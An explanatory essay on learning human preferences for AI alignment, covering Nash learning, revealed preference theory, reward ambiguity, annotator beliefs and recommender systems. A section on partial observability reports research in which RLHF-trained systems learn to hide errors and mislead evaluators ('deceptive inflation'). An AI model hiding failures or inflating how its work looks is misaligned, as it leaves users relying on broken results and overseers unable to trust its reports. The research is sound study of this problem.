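Many later methods also aim to make the final policy converge, instead of an average. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* and describe the duality gap, which measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. This is the best win rate any rival can achieve against the policy, minus the policy's own worst win rate. In the example, the gap is 55% − 45% = 10 points for always giving A and zero for π*.

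Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove fast convergence without a KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This condition holds in this example but fails whenever one answer beats all the others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a stabilised version. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

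For tasks with many steps, it was unclear whether a policy would need to remember everything it had done. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that looks only at the current situation can do as well as any other. They compare how often situations and actions occur in the long run, instead of comparing whole courses of action. This also lets a standard optimisation method solve small problems exactly.

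### What is lost without a score

A reward lets a developer rank any number of answers and keep the best. With circular preferences there may be no best answer, and the winner of a knockout contest can depend on which answers are compared first. Progress is also harder to measure, because each new policy can beat the one before it and the third new one can still be the same as the original.

Guarding against the strongest rival also means doing worse against some others. Against a rival that gives A, B and C equally often, a policy that always gives A wins 55% of comparisons, while π* wins only 50%. Koriyama and Liang object to this pessimism. A tenant who receives one answer has no opponent, and may be better served by the answer that does well against most alternatives.

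Win rates also compress large differences. An answer that wins 99.9% of its comparisons has hardly any advantage in this game over one that wins 99%, although their log-odds are 6.9 and 4.6. This compression limits the damage from extreme scores fitted to unanimous labels, but avoiding a rare disaster may then count for no more than fixing a common irritation. Zhang and colleagues train on log-odds instead, which restores the larger differences but also makes them depend on the assumed noise again.

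How much a developer gains by giving up scores depends on how poorly scores fit the preferences. Koriyama and Liang measure this by finding the scores that best match the pairwise preferences and taking the largest remaining error. For the circle in the table, that error is 0.56 in log-odds, and the largest log-odds is 0.85. When the error is small, the first round of either Nash learning or their own method nearly matches RLHF, and the second round makes most of the remaining correction. A developer with nearly transitive data could therefore start from an ordinary reward and stop after two rounds.

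## Can values be separated from beliefs and mistakes?

At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb and drinks poison because he believes she is dead. She has actually taken a potion that imitates death, and if he had waited, he could have eloped with her. An economist who looked only at his choice would infer that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses this case in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* to argue against the strict form of revealed preference theory, which defines preference by choice.

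1. According to the strict theory, a person prefers x to y if they sometimes choose x when y is available, and never choose y when x is available.
2. Eloping with Juliet was available to Romeo, and he chose death.
3. He will never choose again, so no later choice can contradict this one.
4. The theory therefore implies that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet.
5. But he didn't. He chose death because he believed she was dead.

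Hausman concludes that the definition is false. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer preferences from choices without assuming something about beliefs. Romeo's choices are consistent, so testing them against the axioms of revealed preference would not reveal this problem.

Like Romeo, an annotator who picks answer C without noticing its legal mistake is acting on a false belief. They meant to choose a warm and accurate answer, but the developer records a preference for a warm answer that gets the law wrong.

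### Could economists mean something else by "preference"?

A defender of the theory can say that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, which Hausman calls "preference*". Romeo has a preference* for death, which means only that he chose it, and economists make no claim about his feelings.

Hausman answers that economists cannot work with this notion. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain the rise by investors' beliefs about the prisons and investors' preference for higher returns. But investors can choose only shares, not returns, so no choice reveals that preference directly.

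Game theory has the same problem. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth and she refuses him. He would most like to be accepted, then not to propose, and last to be refused. A game theorist needs this whole ranking to predict what he will do, but Darcy never chooses between being accepted and being refused. The theorist also needs to know what Darcy expects, because with the same preferences he would propose if he expected her to accept and keep quiet if he expected her to refuse.

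In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of an earlier book by Hausman, Decancq wonders how much this matters to working economists, since most of their applications involve fixed beliefs. That is a fair point about shoppers who buy the same apples every week, but it is less reassuring for annotators, who judge new texts on subjects they may know little about.

### Putting beliefs into the options

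Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. In her example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An economist who records a preference for wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. An economist who describes the option as Sam saw it will record a preference for avocado cream and predict better. Similarly, Romeo, who believed Juliet was dead, chose death over life without her. On this account, preferences can still be patterns in choices, and economists don't have to say what goes on in people's minds when they choose.

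Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out two rules for describing a person's options. The description must agree with what the person believes about the available actions and their consequences. It must also include any feature the person perceives that affects their choices, meaning they would sometimes choose differently if they believed the feature was absent. If someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before important meetings, the description has to mention the meeting.

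Hausman replies that this makes the choices themselves unobservable. In an example from Francesco Guala, two men go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at a rival that he wrongly believes is closed. Under Thoma's rules, the two men have made different choices, although anyone watching would see them do the same thing. Hausman adds that finding out what Tony believes usually involves assumptions about what he wants. He also objects that the proposal doesn't help with preferences about things a person cannot choose, such as Darcy's wish that Elizabeth will accept him.

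Beck objects to the second rule. An option has countless features, and the rule keeps only those that make a difference to the person's choices. An important meeting makes a difference but the colour of the cup doesn't, and the obvious reason is that the person cares about staying calm and not about the cup. So the rule selects features by the person's motives, which Thoma wanted to leave out. Existing proposals explicitly select the features that a person's preferences respond to, and Beck argues that if the rule selects the same features, it differs from them only in wording.

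Thoma's position has some defence against this. An experimenter could tell some diners that the paste is wasabi and others that it is avocado, and see whether their choices differ, without needing a theory of why they would. Beck could still say the experiment has measured what the diners want. The disagreement is then largely about what "preference" should refer to. Who is right makes little difference to a developer fitting a reward, who on all three accounts has to know what the annotators believed they were choosing.

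### Slips

Knowing a person's beliefs may not be enough to infer their preferences from their choices. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference, but he allowed that choices reveal preferences fairly easily once beliefs are known. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes the second claim. He imagines an investor who wants the highest return and believes that soybeans will earn more than a mutual fund, but buys the fund because of a sudden emotion or a mistake in placing the order. Someone who knew her belief and saw her purchase would wrongly infer that she prefers lower returns.

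Berneman points out a problem with insisting that the purchase shows she truly expected more from the fund. If an observer can learn her beliefs only from her choices, the observer can no longer take those beliefs as given when inferring her preferences.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave this problem a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases, slips and habits. An observer sees only the result:

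behaviour = planner(reward)

Even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any dataset could contain, many pairs of a planner and a reward would still produce exactly that behaviour. Three such pairs are easy to construct for any person.

| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
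| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward |

According to the first pair, Romeo wanted to drink the poison and did so without error. According to the second, drinking it was what he least wanted to do, and according to the third, he wanted nothing. All three predict everything he does, but they have different implications for how to help him. A machine that maximised the first reward would hand him the poison, while one that maximised the second would do anything but that.

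The fully rational pair fits even people who violate GARP, because its reward can be different in every situation. This amounts to treating apples in week 1 and apples in week 2 as different goods.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such contrived explanations can't be ruled out by preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Suppose the sensible explanation of a person, with their real values and real biases, takes a program of length L. A few more lines can apply the planner to the reward, which gives the person's behaviour, and a few others can turn that behaviour into the reward of the fully rational pair. The resulting program has length L + c, where c is the length of the added lines and is the same for everyone. The rational pair is therefore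 never much more complex than the sensible one, and the same construction works for the other two.

They also argued that the sensible pair is probably the most complex. It contains the information needed to reproduce the behaviour and to identify which actions were mistakes. The contrived pairs leave out the information about mistakes.

The same ambiguity exists in every reward model. Bradley-Terry is a planner, in which people usually pick the answer with the higher reward and sometimes slip. Suppose annotators instead usually pick the answer with the lower reward:

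P(A beats B) = logistic(r(B) − r(A))

A developer could instead fit rewards with a formula that assumes people mostly choose what they think is worse. Every fitted reward would then have the opposite sign, but the predictions and the loss would be the same, so the developer could not learn from any comparison of A with B which formula is right. Developers use the usual formula because they assume that people mostly choose what they think is better.

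### What could narrow it down?

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that learning what people want requires assumptions about how values and behaviour are related, and that these assumptions cannot be derived from behaviour, however much of it is observed. They did not conclude that the task is impossible, since people infer each other's wishes all the time.

One approach is to assume particular kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) models people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. If someone heading for a vegetarian café stops at a doughnut shop on the way, an ordinary model infers that they prefer doughnuts. The richer model can also infer that they wanted the vegetarian meal and failed to foresee the temptation. But it can identify only the kinds of error it includes, and must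 attribute any other odd behaviour to unusual values or chance.

Similarly, behavioural economists often try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have had without errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach as psychologically and philosophically problematic. It assumes that people have a consistent set of preferences inside them and that psychological errors stop them from acting on it. If someone's choice changes with the order of the options, there may be no right answer about which choice was the mistake.

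What people say is another source of evidence. Romeo says in the tomb that Juliet is dead, which tells the audience what he believes. An annotator who explains a choice by writing "C gets the law right" has revealed a false belief that a developer could check. An experimenter can also pay people for correct predictions to find out what they expect. However, speech is also behaviour, and the three contrived pairs can reproduce Romeo's lines as easily as his actions. Learning from his words requires assuming that he mostly means what he says. Paying for predictions works only if people want the money more than they enjoy betting on a long shot. These assumptions are modest and probably true in most cases, but they come from outside the data.

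A third approach uses tasks where researchers already know the person's aim. If a chess player wants to win, a losing move is evidence about how that player makes mistakes, and a model of those mistakes may help to interpret the same person's choices elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a version of this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people with various biases, then used it to infer their rewards. Learning how people plan could work better than assuming the wrong model of their planning, but the network only approximated planning, which lost some of the benefit. The approach also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both settings, but a player's blunders under time pressure may reveal little about how they would judge legal advice.

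### What are annotators comparing?

The planner also includes how annotators understand the comparison. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Bradley Knox and colleagues questioned this in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), and proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measured this by regret, the amount lost by not acting in the best possible way. Where actions have predictable results, and without discounting,

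regret = V(start) − (reward collected in the clip + V(end))

Here V is the highest total reward that the robot could still collect from a given situation.

Suppose a robot has to reach its charger and gets a reward of -1 for every step. Two clips each begin five steps from the charger and last two steps. In one, the robot walks towards the charger, and in the other it walks away.

| Clip | Steps to the charger at the end | Total reward | Regret |
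|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the charger | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from the charger | 7 | −2 | 4 |

If people compared total rewards, they would choose each clip half the time. If their log-odds depended on regret instead, they would choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and scoring of a simple delivery game on a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they could calculate both quantities for each clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards fitted with the regret model led to policies that did better in the game. The researchers also proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward equivalent to the true one, while unlimited choices based on total reward sometimes don't.

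A developer who assumes the wrong model may still learn a useful reward. In the charger example, fitting total rewards to choices based on regret gives 0 for each step towards the charger and −2 for each step away. This is the original reward plus potential shaping with V as the potential, so the best route stays the same. But the learned numbers already contain a plan for reaching the charger. Suppose someone closes a door on that route. If the learned reward depends only on the robot's position and the direction it tries to move, pushing against the door still scores 0, and the robot could keep pushing indefinitely.

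For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two models make the same predictions. The regret of an answer is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward, and the best possible answer is the same for both sides of the comparison, so its reward cancels out. The difference between the models matters for robots, and for assistants that do long tasks in many steps while annotators judge only parts of the work.

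Regret compares the robot with one that acts perfectly from then on. Sylee Dandekar and colleagues argued in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that people's judgements depend on what they believe the robot can do. Suppose two people who want the same thing compare two clips. One clip ends at a narrow bridge, two steps from the charger, and the other ends on a wide path, six steps away. The clips are otherwise equally good. The first person trusts the robot's balance, so they expect a further penalty of 2 from the bridge and 6 from the path, and will choose the bridge 98% of the time. The second thinks the robot has a 10% chance of falling, with a penalty of 50, so they expect a penalty of about 7 from the bridge and will choose it only 27% of the time.

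In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected people's preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. In simulations, policies trained on the preferences of annotators who assumed the agent would act perfectly were often worse than those trained on the preferences of annotators with other beliefs. The researchers also proved a limit on how far the final policy can fall short, which depends on the gap between annotators' beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. Developers could therefore improve their data by telling annotators what the agent can and can't do, though its abilities change during training.

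Developers can also try to get annotators to choose in the way the fitting procedure assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three human studies in which they showed people the quantities in the chosen model, trained them to use it, or reworded the question. Each method brought people's choices closer to the model. This leaves less for the developer to guess, but only when someone can tell annotators what to look at.

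### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An annotator may understand the task and still misjudge what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using judgements from people who watched it on video. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because they believed it was holding the ball.

Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this kind of error in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assumed that evaluators see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and compare behaviours by the average reward they expect under that belief. For example, if an assistant has to install some software, its evaluators might see only the final screen.

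| What happened | What evaluators see | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Clean screen | 3 |
| It failed and the assistant left the error message | Error message | 0 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error message | Clean screen | −1 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, because the user will rely on software that isn't there. Suppose evaluators think a clean screen means success 80% of the time. They will then value a clean screen at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2, and so prefer a hidden failure to an honest one 90% of the time, compared with 27% if they could see everything. A policy trained on these judgements will learn to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system makes its performance look better than it is.

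Evaluators with more realistic beliefs would not solve the problem. Even if they knew that the assistant hid every failure and that half its installations failed, they would still value a clean screen at 1 and an error message at 0. The assistant gains by hiding errors as long as evaluators think a clean screen means success more than a quarter of the time.

Evaluators' doubts can also make a system waste effort proving it did well. Suppose the assistant can print a long log showing that the installation worked, but the clutter reduces the reward from 3 to 2.5. Evaluators will usually prefer the log, because they value a clean screen at only 2.2. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

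Later experiments found that people make this kind of error with language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check either a model's answers to questions about a text or computer programs it had written. RLHF did not make the models better at these tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

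### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the developer knows what evaluators believed, it may be possible to correct for it. Let s be the reward for a successful installation and h the reward for a hidden failure, with an honest failure at 0. Evaluators prefer a clean screen to an error message 90% of the time, so the developer knows that

0.8s + 0.2h = 2.2

Rewards of s = 3 and h = −1 fit this equation, but so do s = 2.5 and h = 1, which would reward the assistant for hiding its errors. More comparisons of the same screens won't show which pair is right. But if the developer shows evaluators the full record of some hidden failures, they will prefer these to honest failures only 27% of the time. This implies h = −1, and the equation then gives s = 3. That value of s depends on evaluators having been 80% sure of success. If the developer wrongly believed they were 95% sure, the same data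 would give s = 2.4.

It is unrealistic to write down evaluators' probabilities for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs by features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole. An evaluator's rating depends on the features they believe are present, while the true value depends on the features that really are:

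rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (reward for the feature)

true value = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (reward for the feature)

The rewards are the same in both lines, so a developer who knows the believed strengths can work out the rewards from the ratings and then apply them to what actually happened. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Together with her known beliefs about the stories' features, these ratings imply rewards of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons.

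This works only if the beliefs vary enough. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security hole that they miss. Since they never believe a hole is present, their ratings give no information about how bad one would be, and a reward that favours security holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece with a hole they do notice solves the problem. Suppose they rate a valid program with an unnoticed hole at 4, and a similar one with a noticed hole at 1. The reward for a hole is then −3, and the true value of the first program is also 1. The evaluator can miss some holes, as long as the developer knows which ones.

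Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Any remaining ambiguity in the inferred values comes from changes to the feature rewards that alter no rating. If none of these changes affects the true values, the ratings determine those values completely. This ambiguity is separate from the reward invariances that remain even when a judge sees everything.

In practice, nobody has a list of the features an evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a developer can use a different list, provided that some linear translation turns the developer's features into the evaluator's and also matches what the evaluator believes about each observation. They suggest taking the features from the internal workings of a large AI model. Research with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that convert a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, gives some reason to hope that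 such a translation exists. But a broader list of features can leave more of the evaluator's values undetermined, so it may need more varied ratings. The proposal is preliminary and theoretical, and it would need a model that can detect what an evaluator has overlooked, including in work too difficult for the evaluator to check.

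## Do people's choices and ratings show what they value?

Suppose an annotator knows the law, spots the mistake in answer C and makes no errors when choosing. Their choices may still not reflect what they value, because people sometimes act from duty or follow a rule.

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show that people's choices may not reveal their preferences. In one version, two prisoners each get two years if both stay silent and ten years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twenty years. Each cares only about their own sentence, so each would do better by confessing, whatever the other does. But both follow a code that forbids informing on a partner, so both stay silent. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's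 sentence. They serve two years instead of ten because neither acted on their preference. Sen thought economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn preferences from introspection and conversation, and underestimated how hard it is to learn them from behaviour.

Sen developed the idea in *Rational Fools* (1977). His argument depends on separating self-interest, sympathy and commitment, as Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005). Someone who gives money to a campaign against torture because reports of torture distress them acts from sympathy, and will feel better if the campaign succeeds. Someone who gives because torture is wrong, and expects to be worse off for giving, acts from commitment. The two donations look the same, but only the first is evidence about the donor's own welfare. Sen concluded that a single preference ranking describes a person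 too simply, and proposed adding metarankings, which rank possible preference rankings. For example, a person who prefers meat to vegetables might wish they preferred vegetables.

An economist can keep a single ranking of a person's options by defining preference to include every motive, including duty. Someone who donates out of duty then prefers to donate. This definition is coherent, but under it, satisfying a person's preference no longer implies that they are better off.

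Annotators may follow their instructions instead of their own taste. The developer wants this if their job is to apply the developer's standard to more cases than the developer could read. But if the developer is trying to learn what the public values, choices made this way are evidence only about the instructions.

### Preferences formed by the question

Unlike Sen's donor, other people may not have a settled value until somebody asks. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read a description of the same programmes that counted deaths instead. It said that 400 people would die under the first, while the second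 had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

| Wording | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Both wordings are accurate, so correcting a false belief would not settle which choice shows their real preference. Psychologists call a preference constructed when people form it during the task from whatever considerations come to mind.

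The form of a question, as well as its wording, can affect which option people seem to prefer. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. A developer who asks people both to compare two answers and to score them might similarly find that the comparisons favor one answer and the scores favor the other.

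Constructed preferences can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be defensible. Random utility models handle this case well, but they treat it the same way as cases where the annotator has no view or responds to something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, only as a hypothesis, that annotators' stress also shifts their labels. Preference data often include timestamps, so a developer could at least check whether choices drift during a working day.

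### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question at different times. He thought they had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two public datasets with 100-point scales.

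In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes because the content gave people nothing to have a view about, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, and a reader could find that reply either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

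These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on how the researchers read each case. In their main analysis of PRISM, 20% of similar pairs had conflicting scores, compared with 55% in an appendix that used a much larger pool of pairs.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

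The paper's headline claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. For this analysis the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected if the same annotator's ratings were grouped at random)

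They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but 11 of those changes came from removing the more consistent annotators.

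The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

It is also unclear whether this measure identifies people without stable views, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a plan to stalk a person at 90 has a high variance within the theme but may be judging carefully, while someone who rates everything to do with privacy as very harmful has a low variance. The more consistent annotators did rate content as more harmful on average, so filtering by this measure makes the standard stricter and may discard careful distinctions along with unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

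Repeating questions is a more direct test and is cheap. In one example, a project collects 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, for a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% of them adds 500 ratings and $250. If the repeats are far enough apart that annotators don't remember their first answers, large changes in their ratings suggest they had no stable preference to measure.

### What people do, say and endorse

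A developer who doubts that people's choices show what they value can ask them what they want, or ask again after they have had time to think. People have a reason to take care over choices with real consequences, but those choices also reflect habit, impulse and duty. People can also say what they want in matters that nobody gets to choose, but a careless answer has few consequences for them, and they may say what sounds respectable.

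People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They sometimes secretly handed over the photograph the person hadn't chosen and asked the person to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

A person endorses a choice on reflection if they still stand by it after considering the relevant facts and alternatives. In the disease experiment, a researcher could show people both wordings and ask which programme they would defend. Their answers would probably be better evidence of their values than either choice alone. But this process takes time, the researcher decides what to show them, and some people may remain torn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons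 and levels of abstraction, which leaves it unclear which layer should take priority when they conflict.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show people, are a good place to test these differences because platforms record what users do in great detail, and researchers can ask the same users what they wanted to see.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest absent-mindedly eats them all. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

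In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". After each item, system 1 takes the user straight to the next one with probability p. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item, but after each one there is a probability 1 − q that it has had enough and gets nothing from any more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average there are 1/(1 − q) items before system 2 has had enough, and system 1 then adds p/(1 − p) more. Therefore

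session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.92 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
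| More tempting still | 0.9 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The first two changes both lengthen sessions from 11 items to 14, but one makes the user worse off and the other better off. A platform that watches only session length can't tell which change it has made. The last row shows how a platform can lose its most active users. System 2 foresees a 19-item session that isn't worth having, so the user stops opening the app.

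The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, so its failure comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from pursuing profit. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. But the model cannot show that system 2's preferences are the ones that matter, because it assumes this.

### An audit of Twitter

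Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers showed each person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

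| Outcome | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

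Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. People also said they very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets in general, so their behavior matched their stated preference. The two differed for political tweets, where the algorithm's selection was angrier and people said they wanted it less.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting top ten contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Following stated preferences could thus reduce people's exposure to the other side, which some of them might regret on reflection.

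The researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But the researchers chose that tie-break themselves, rather than deriving it from the users' answers.

The evidence comes from a single period and a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. The pool was also only twenty tweets, about half of them selected based on engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from political opponents that people would be glad to read.

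### Which choices should count?

Welfare economists need a way to judge whether people are better off even when their choices conflict. In *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel use "ancillary conditions" to mean circumstances, such as wording or order, that can change what someone chooses from the same options. Standard economics assumes these conditions make no difference.

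In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule that drops this assumption. The rule uses only admissible choices, meaning those that should count as evidence about the person's welfare. It ranks option x above option y if the person never chooses y in these choices when x is available. In the disease problem, some people switch programmes when the wording changes. If a person's choices under both wordings are admissible, the rule doesn't rank either programme above the other.

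The rule cannot produce a cycle if choices from every menu are admissible, because the person has to choose something from each menu. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, they could not choose any of the three from a menu of all three, since each would be outranked by another. Bernheim and Rangel also show that, under weak assumptions, no other welfare criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

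The drawback is that the rule often cannot rank a pair. When more circumstances are admissible, there are more conflicts, so the rule can rank fewer pairs. A developer who wants a score for every answer would have to get the missing comparisons elsewhere.

Many difficult cases depend on which choices are admissible as evidence of what a person values. Suppose someone watches one video after another at night, but each morning sets the app to stop after one. If both choices are admissible, neither watching nor stopping ranks higher. If only one is admissible, the option the person chose on that occasion ranks higher. Bernheim and Rangel allow other evidence, such as signs that a person misunderstood the options, to help decide which choices to exclude. Excluding a choice made under a false belief is fairly uncontroversial, but excluding the night's choice as impulsive requires someone to judge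 that the person's calmer wishes matter more.

Even choices that never conflict can mislead us about what people want. Sen's guest wants as much cake as possible but, out of politeness, never takes the largest slice, so the rule ranks that slice below the others. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose consistent choices minimise their own happiness, much like the anti-rational planner, and conclude that economists can't discuss welfare without referring to people's mental preferences. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the choice-based approach because it avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

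### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They oppose the view that aligning an AI system means satisfying one person's preferences, or many people's combined preferences, as far as possible. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. A score of 2.48 for the tenant's letter doesn't record whether annotators liked its honesty, its usefulness or its brevity, and a system would need to know why they liked it to act well in an unfamiliar case. They also argue that some values may not be comparable on a single scale.

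They propose instead that an AI system meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. A legal assistant, for example, might have a duty to state the law correctly even when a tenant would rather hear something comforting.

*Constructive Alignment* adds that a system can also satisfy preferences by changing them. A recommender that teaches its users to enjoy whatever is easiest to supply would score well on their expressed preferences, and those preferences alone wouldn't distinguish it from a system that respected what users originally wanted.

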